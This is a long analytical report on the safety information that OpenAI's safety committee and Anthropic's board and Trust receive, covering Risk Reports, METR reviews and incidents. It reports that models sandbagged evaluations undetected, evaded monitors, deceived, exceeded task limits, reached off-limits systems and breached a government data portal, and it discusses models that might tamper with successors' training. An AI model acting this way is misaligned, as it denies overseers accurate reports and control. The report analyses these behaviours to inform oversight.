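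OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mainly from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. They still affect how much weight the good results deserve, and directors who were given the refusal rates without these findings would have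 learned less than they could from OpenAI's website.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed the limits of a task.

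Jackson describes the decision as OpenAI's own and "seemingly unilateral", and Jain is the only official he names. The committee's role is not public. It may have had none, since it does not need to halt a release that management has already cancelled. Its members may also have asked for more data, leading management to give up on the model. Some earlier delays came about this way, according to Kolter.

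The case shows why the committee's power should not depend on capability thresholds. The reported problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior, not a new capability. If executives had wanted to go ahead, the committee could have stopped them on those grounds, provided it had seen the alignment results. The committee also has reason to keep following the model, because OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base.

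Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it, given the money at stake. The committee is meant to partly address that objection, since its members must consider only the mission. But OpenAI has not said whether they took part in the decision, which makes the safeguard less convincing.

### The Australian Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Young's *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised for its response.

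Who decided when to tell the Australian government is not public, and neither is the committee's role. Jackson writes that OpenAI seemingly left officials uninformed for weeks. That is compatible with the longer gap between June and September if the company took some time to discover the breach. The committee was already overseeing the Hugging Face review when OpenAI said in late July that it was also examining broader activity by its models and notifying the owners of affected services. If that work uncovered the Medicare breach, the committee was well placed to ask whether anyone had told the Australian government.

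In this case, the committee needed a list of the outside organisations that OpenAI's models had affected and the date the company had notified each one. The power to halt a release would have been little help. State law sets separate deadlines for reporting some incidents to the authorities, but a director shouldn't need a legal deadline to ask for such a list.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

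On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he will also observe the PBC's board without a vote. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, and more recently worked on testing advanced models for the US government.

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals, which do not limit his work on the committee, reduce the risk that he would influence official tests of OpenAI or its competitors while helping to oversee OpenAI.

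In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his decision to join the board neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

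The committee does poorly by that standard because so little of its work is visible. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September 10, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. Christiano's expertise should still help in private, because a director who has spent years on alignment research is much more likely to notice what is missing from a set of test results.

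### Staff, independence and outside checks

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources for its job. The nonprofit has hired people for its grant-making and general operations, but the coalition found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help oversee the PBC. California's agreement requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides, so the board could probably fix any shortage of committee staff.

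The board may be reluctant to press the point, because nearly all its members also sit on the PBC's board. When the coalition wrote its critique, Kolter was the only exception. OpenAI had promised a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's version of that commitment. California's version refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

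The coalition also argues that OpenAI has weakened its commitments by publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, which is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and is the one that exposes the company to penalties under California law. When it introduced the newer document in May, however, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This answers the charge that OpenAI has replaced its older promises, but it doesn't address the point that those promises may be harder to enforce, or the coalition's questions about the committee's staff and what its members knew before July.

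It has become less clear who prepares the assessments that the committee relies on. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI has given its Preparedness team's duties to other groups, though the company disputes reports that it broke up the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes two reasonable arguments for such a change: warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who work beside engineers may understand the models better. The drawback for the committee is that the people assessing a model may now answer to the people building it.

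Outside assessors could make up for some of this. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The assessors would be most useful to the committee if they could bring it worrying results directly, before a launch and without asking management first.

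## Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's policy entitles its directors to more of the reasoning behind a safety decision than OpenAI has promised its committee, but Anthropic's directors usually get it after management has decided. The same papers go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. Stokel-Walker reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and that its founders kept just over half of the votes on general matters. Control is therefore split between the founders and the trustees, while the two executives who run the safety process decide most releases.

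### From the draft to the board

The Risk Report is the main safety document for Anthropic's board and the Trust. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes one every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models, and internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones because they might act against their developers' intentions or can automate research. Specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback only after that.

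The report must explain whether the benefits of the models justify the remaining risks, and describe any safeguards that have changed since the last report. It must also reassess whether some earlier decisions to use new models inside the company still appear reasonable. A director who keeps the previous report can compare the two.

The internal feedback may be the most useful part, because a tester who distrusts a result can say so there and expect the objection to reach the directors. Outside experts have less assurance that the directors will see their comments. The two executives receive those comments along with the draft, but the policy doesn't list them among the papers the executives must pass on.

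The exception is a decision in which marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for comparison with other developers' risks, plays "a major role". Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report before management can act. Suppose a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, its safeguards are imperfect, and two competitors already sell similar models. Executives would need both approvals if they justified the release mainly by pointing to the competitors' models.

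This is a sensible place for a veto, because one careless competitor can make almost any risk look small by comparison. However, whether the veto applies depends largely on how executives describe their reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 version, says approval is necessary when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk. In version 3.4, approval is required when the argument plays a "major role", and the policy doesn't specify who judges that. If the argument plays a smaller part and Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, the company must add material such as a comparison with competitors' safeguards and an account of its efforts to encourage regulation. An executive could honestly describe the comparison as a supporting point, and the directors would then learn of the decision afterwards.

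When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, it must send them the report within a week of giving it to the directors and trustees, and it asks them to publish comments within 30 days. Directors therefore first read the report without the reviewers' conclusions. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before directors read the report, and may later require this.

A full review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the report's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review of any report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but only has to consult the board.

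### What else the board and the Trust receive

| Information | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risk analysis | "Regularly" | The Trust |
| Updates on reports of possible noncompliance | Every quarter | The board |
| Confirmed noncompliance with a material safety risk | Promptly | The board |
| Goals for improving safety, in the Frontier Safety Roadmap | While the roadmap is in force | The board, the Trust and all full-time employees |
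| Proposed changes to the policy | Before they take effect | The board, which must approve them after consulting the Trust |

In April 2026, Anthropic made briefings for the trustees a formal requirement. Management gives these briefings "regularly", which could mean every week or twice a year. They cover training and testing, so trustees should hear about some models before a Risk Report on them exists. The policy doesn't promise the board similar briefings, although directors may well receive them at ordinary meetings.

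The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's share filing. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing products before sale, but neither man has made his career in AI research. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the committee "helps oversee model safety and security". This role is much vaguer than that of OpenAI's committee, which has the explicit power to halt a release. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, papers go to the whole board, so the committee's access to information before a launch depends on other rules or on habit.

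Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or under their own names, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Management must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and record what it found. Its quarterly updates to the board include the reports it could not confirm. Otherwise, the managers who investigate a complaint could keep it from the directors by rejecting it. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an updated procedure that also lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

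A channel like this might have helped Mira Murati in 2023, when she discovered that Sam Altman had misreported a lawyer's advice about a safety review. It would have given her a recognised way to put the matter on record, and the board would have heard of it within three months. It might not have kept Altman out of the investigation, though. Anthropic's policy requires at least one recipient of a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to be a director, but it has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who shares the final say on risk. The channel also covers only breaches of the policy, so a tester who thinks the executives followed every step and still made a dangerous decision would have to rely on the internal feedback instead.

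At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice an error. Until July 2026, the policy promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some details had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Fewer people can now check the most sensitive evidence, though 200 is still far more than the board could consult itself.

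About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside firm or group to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This kind of review can find problems. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The second lapse was more important because it could have made a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged both to pose minimal risk. The annual review covers only procedure, so a badly reasoned Risk Report would pass if it had gone to the required people.

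The board approves changes to the policy, and Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. One of them gave the Trust its powers over outside review, but directors would need only to consult the trustees before removing those powers. The Trust's main protection against that is its ability to replace directors.

### When the board heard before a release

Under version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic prepared a Capability Report on what a new model could do and, where necessary, a Safeguards Report on its protections. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to deploy the model, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Trust before going ahead. They did not need the directors' agreement, but a director who objected could ask for a meeting before the release. Under version 3.4,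 customers may already have used a model for months by the time a director objects to it.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, planned for directors to approve the tests in advance. Anthropic dropped that plan in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the 2026 rewrite is that one developer can't control the overall risk from AI. The older policy committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose the chance to do useful safety research. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026)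 also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Practical problems also contributed. Anthropic had found it too rigid to list in advance the controls that future models would need. Its tests were also becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026 the company said that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required more subjective judgements than it would like. A three-month testing cycle had also led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

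These are good reasons to write a long report on all the models together every few months, but much weaker reasons to drop the notice to directors before a launch, because Anthropic has fresh evidence then anyway. Sharma notes that, according to the share filing, a specialist team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Sending the board a two-page summary of that work would take little effort.

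The rewrite also changed what directors have to judge. Under version 2.2, they could ask whether a model had crossed a published threshold and whether the corresponding safeguards were in place. With a Risk Report, they instead have to assess an argument that a model's benefits justify its risks. This may be a more honest account of the decision, but the argument is harder for a part-time director to challenge.

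### Models released between two Risk Reports

Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. In February 2026 it was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. By late October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was discussing users' reactions to Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

A hypothetical schedule shows what the board could expect to receive on models like these. Suppose Anthropic publishes one Risk Report on March 1 and the next on September 1, the longest gap the policy allows. Each report must cover the models in use on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose the September report uses the earliest date allowed, August 2.

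| Model | Event | Separate risk analysis the company must publish | First Risk Report certain to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | April 10: public release of a significantly more capable model | Yes, when it releases the model | September 1 |
| B | May 20: public release of a small upgrade | No | September 1 |
| C | June 15: Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research | Yes, within 30 days | September 1 |
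| D | August 10: public release of another small upgrade | No | The next one, due by March 1 |

Directors would receive the Risk Report on Model A almost five months after the model's release. They could read the separate analysis when it became public in April, but the policy does not require executives to send it to the board first. For Model B they would have the system card, the public document on a model's tests and safeguards that normally accompanies a release. Model D is released eight days too late for the September report and may not be covered until the following March. The longest possible wait for a report is about seven months, for a model released the day after a coverage date.

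Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis of a public release only if management decides that the model is "significantly more capable". Spending less time on small upgrades is reasonable because they are usually less dangerous, but a model can become more dangerous by deceiving people more often, even if its skills barely improve. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem of that kind. If Model D behaved the same way, Anthropic's executives might well stop the launch themselves, but if they didn't, the policy would not require them to tell the board beforehand.

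Some of these gaps may be smaller in practice. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant deployment decisions, and the trustees receive briefings. The safety and risk committee could also ask to see the results for every model before release, and a standing request for them would restore most of what version 2.2 provided.

### Who elects the directors

Until shortly before the listing, outsiders knew little about the Trust's legal terms. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, could still describe them as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed its proposed charter and the trust agreement with US regulators. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

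| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | A company organised by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |

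The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders and the ordinary shareholders vote on the other three, and the founders' 50.1% of the votes is enough to decide all three. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

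Before the listing, the three seats outside the Trust's control belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The Trust had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and its fourth seat was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The Trust's directors held three of the six filled seats, so Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that divided them from the other three. The trustees could end this weakness by filling the vacant seat.

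One of the Trust's four board seats belongs to a "designated" director. When the trustees choose this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, 凤凰网 reports. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", KSL explains.

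The trustees can therefore choose three directors freely, but the fourth, who gives them their majority, must be acceptable to the committee or the staff. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In a dispute over safety, employees might side with the trustees, since many join Anthropic because of its mission, but they might equally back the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

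The balance will shift as founders leave. Once most of them have gone and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes it harder for shareholders to replace the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The filing also allows for the possibility that the Trust's shares will cease to exist. If that happened, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but no independent body would choose most of them.

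### How shareholders could override the Trust

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the design, describes this as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions. The required majority would grow over time, as people gained experience with the Trust and the technology became more powerful.

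Some protection of this kind is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise become impossible to remove. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that nobody could assess the safeguard without knowing the size of the majority. If a few big investors such as Amazon and Google held enough shares, they might be able to override the trustees easily. The listing makes that alliance harder to form because it adds many more shareholders. But the 2023 description predates the founders' special share, so the founders' wishes now matter at least as much as Amazon's or Google's.

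Shareholders can sue to defend the Trust, but Sharma reports that an investor or group must first hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so 10% would be worth about $150 billion if every share carried a vote. The required stake is worth less because some shares have no vote, but very few investors could afford it. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the trust agreement. In practice, the trustees would probably have to defend themselves.

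### Whether the Trust is a real check

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the company's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't make its directors answerable to the public, which is why Anthropic set up the Trust. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to refuse such an offer, and more reason to, because the people who elect most of them would not profit from a sale.

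The Trust's legal position is in some ways better than that of OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, who needed an insider's vote to dismiss Altman. Once all four Trust seats are filled, the directors who hold them can outvote the rest of the board. The trustees also receive the same Risk Reports as the directors and can ask for an outside review if they distrust one. The Trust has now elected half of the sitting directors and must approve some Risk Reports, so it is hard to argue that it is powerless, as one plausibly could in its early years.

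It is much less clear that the trustees could stop a particular release. The policy requires their approval only if the decision to release rests largely on comparison with competitors. If they learned of a launch three days ahead and thought the model's safeguards were inadequate, they could call the chief executive or ask the directors they elected to intervene. They could also request an outside review, but reviewers have 30 days to comment and the policy does not suspend the launch during the review. Replacing directors would take time too, and the new directors would still have to persuade or overrule management.

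Expertise is another limit. In late October the Trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the Trust; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist appointed that month (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. Trustees without a technical background will struggle to find errors in a Risk Report themselves, which makes their power to bring in outside reviewers more valuable.

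Financial pressure will probably test the arrangement more than the wording of the charter will. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a long delay to a major model could be very expensive. Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to work out the effects of a 90-day delay. This is good advice for Anthropic's directors in particular, because if they first see those figures during an argument over a release, they will have no way to check executives' claims that a pause would ruin the company.

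## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and its outside review

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of July 15. Directors and trustees receive the underlying report once two executives have approved it, so the public edition is probably as close as outsiders can get to an AI company's board papers on safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, later checked part of the report against internal data. Its review lets readers compare what they could verify themselves with what a reviewer with access to internal data could.

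### The case on misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For now the danger is greatest inside AI companies, where such a model might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment focuses on Mythos 5 and on "Model 2", an internal model that appears more powerful and that Anthropic does not plan to release.

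Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
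5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment of the pervasive kind.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

A director with no technical training can find the weakest point in this argument, which is its heavy dependence on claim 3. Claim 6 offers only modest protection if a model is thoroughly misaligned. Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, its work with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. The conclusion it draws from each is more cautious than claim 3. That is reasonable if the four are independent, because several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong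 case. But a model that recognises tests could make both the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models unreliable. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that such recognition is more common than Anthropic believes.

METR reviewed this section too, in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning but can't establish whether the test records support it.

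The report also makes a correction that required access to internal records. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and it has now revised that report's verdict. Even a director who read the whole February report would have been misinformed about the safeguards.

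### The case on AI speeding up research

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at double the normal rate, and requires that automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. The normal rate is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the work.

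Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's gains in computing power and algorithms multiply a model's effective scale by 9. Because gains compound, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower threshold, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", the same as before. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that its models wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It also said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". But the evidence for the rating had become weaker. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based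 tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to reveal much about their capabilities.

Outsiders could learn something from public figures. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). He stressed that some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, his estimate was of productivity and could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

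Anthropic expressed less confidence in the unredacted report than in the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the unredacted report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public edition did not see that sentence. A director with no knowledge of machine learning could have found the difference by comparing the two versions.

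### What METR found

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

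In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Measure | Estimated pace compared with the earlier period |
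|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from the index | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Most of the data come from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

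Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise a steady pace. The internal data on unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the reviewers do not seem to have simply found what they expected.

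METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the growth in progress on a logarithmic scale. This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, but it matters less for the threshold, which only requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling.

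The same day, METR published a separate assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agree that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but think Anthropic may plausibly have crossed its threshold by then. They found that the report had understated the acceleration. Using figures in the private version, they calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports them as saying that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

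Both sides thought the immediate danger was low, but they disagreed about a warning. The difference matters to a board because a director who reads "not yet" may leave the subject until the next report, while one who reads "about two, and we can't tell which side" would probably want to discuss it at the next meeting.

### What Anthropic redacted and how it replied

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz says the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

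METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Anthropic had faced this problem before, when it attributed a jump in the abilities of its model Mythos Preview to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence and also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The problem will probably get worse, because research secrets are often the best evidence on whether AI is automating research.

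In a December 4 letter answering questions from a House of Commons committee, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

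Anthropic can reasonably withhold training secrets from the public, and even from a foreign parliament, but the case for withholding them doesn't extend to its own directors, because they owe the company confidentiality. A director could ask for METR's unredacted review, though the scaling policy does not say that directors receive it automatically.

### A threshold met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it, based on the policy and METR's public findings (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed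 in current ones.

At least on Anthropic's account, the outcome therefore depended on the words "observe or expect". The wording also changes what a director should ask. A threshold that depends on observation can be crossed only after the fact, perhaps when the faster models are already in use. If expectation is enough, executives can act earlier, but they must rely on a forecast that no test of a current model can confirm.

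The public statement in August about a factor of two described the pace of research at the time, but the policy also required a view of what was coming. Because the central estimate was just below two, directors had an obvious reason to ask whether management expected to pass two before the next Risk Report. An executive could honestly have said no, but the answer would have been on record, and directors could have compared it with what the company said in November.

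Expecting this threshold in advance gives the board time to ask about safeguards before they are needed. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and to attack its own safeguards more effectively than its paid outside testers do. Directors could ask which of these measures are already working, and what the company will do if faster models arrive before the rest are ready.

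It is unclear whether outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is now compulsory. The requirement applies only if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of future models. It could therefore argue that no current model has crossed it and that review remains optional. The board should get a clear answer on this before the next report, due by February 14, 2027.

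### What a clean test result can support

Directors will often read that a model "never" did something dangerous in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would get through all *n* trials without failing less than 5% of the time.

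Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

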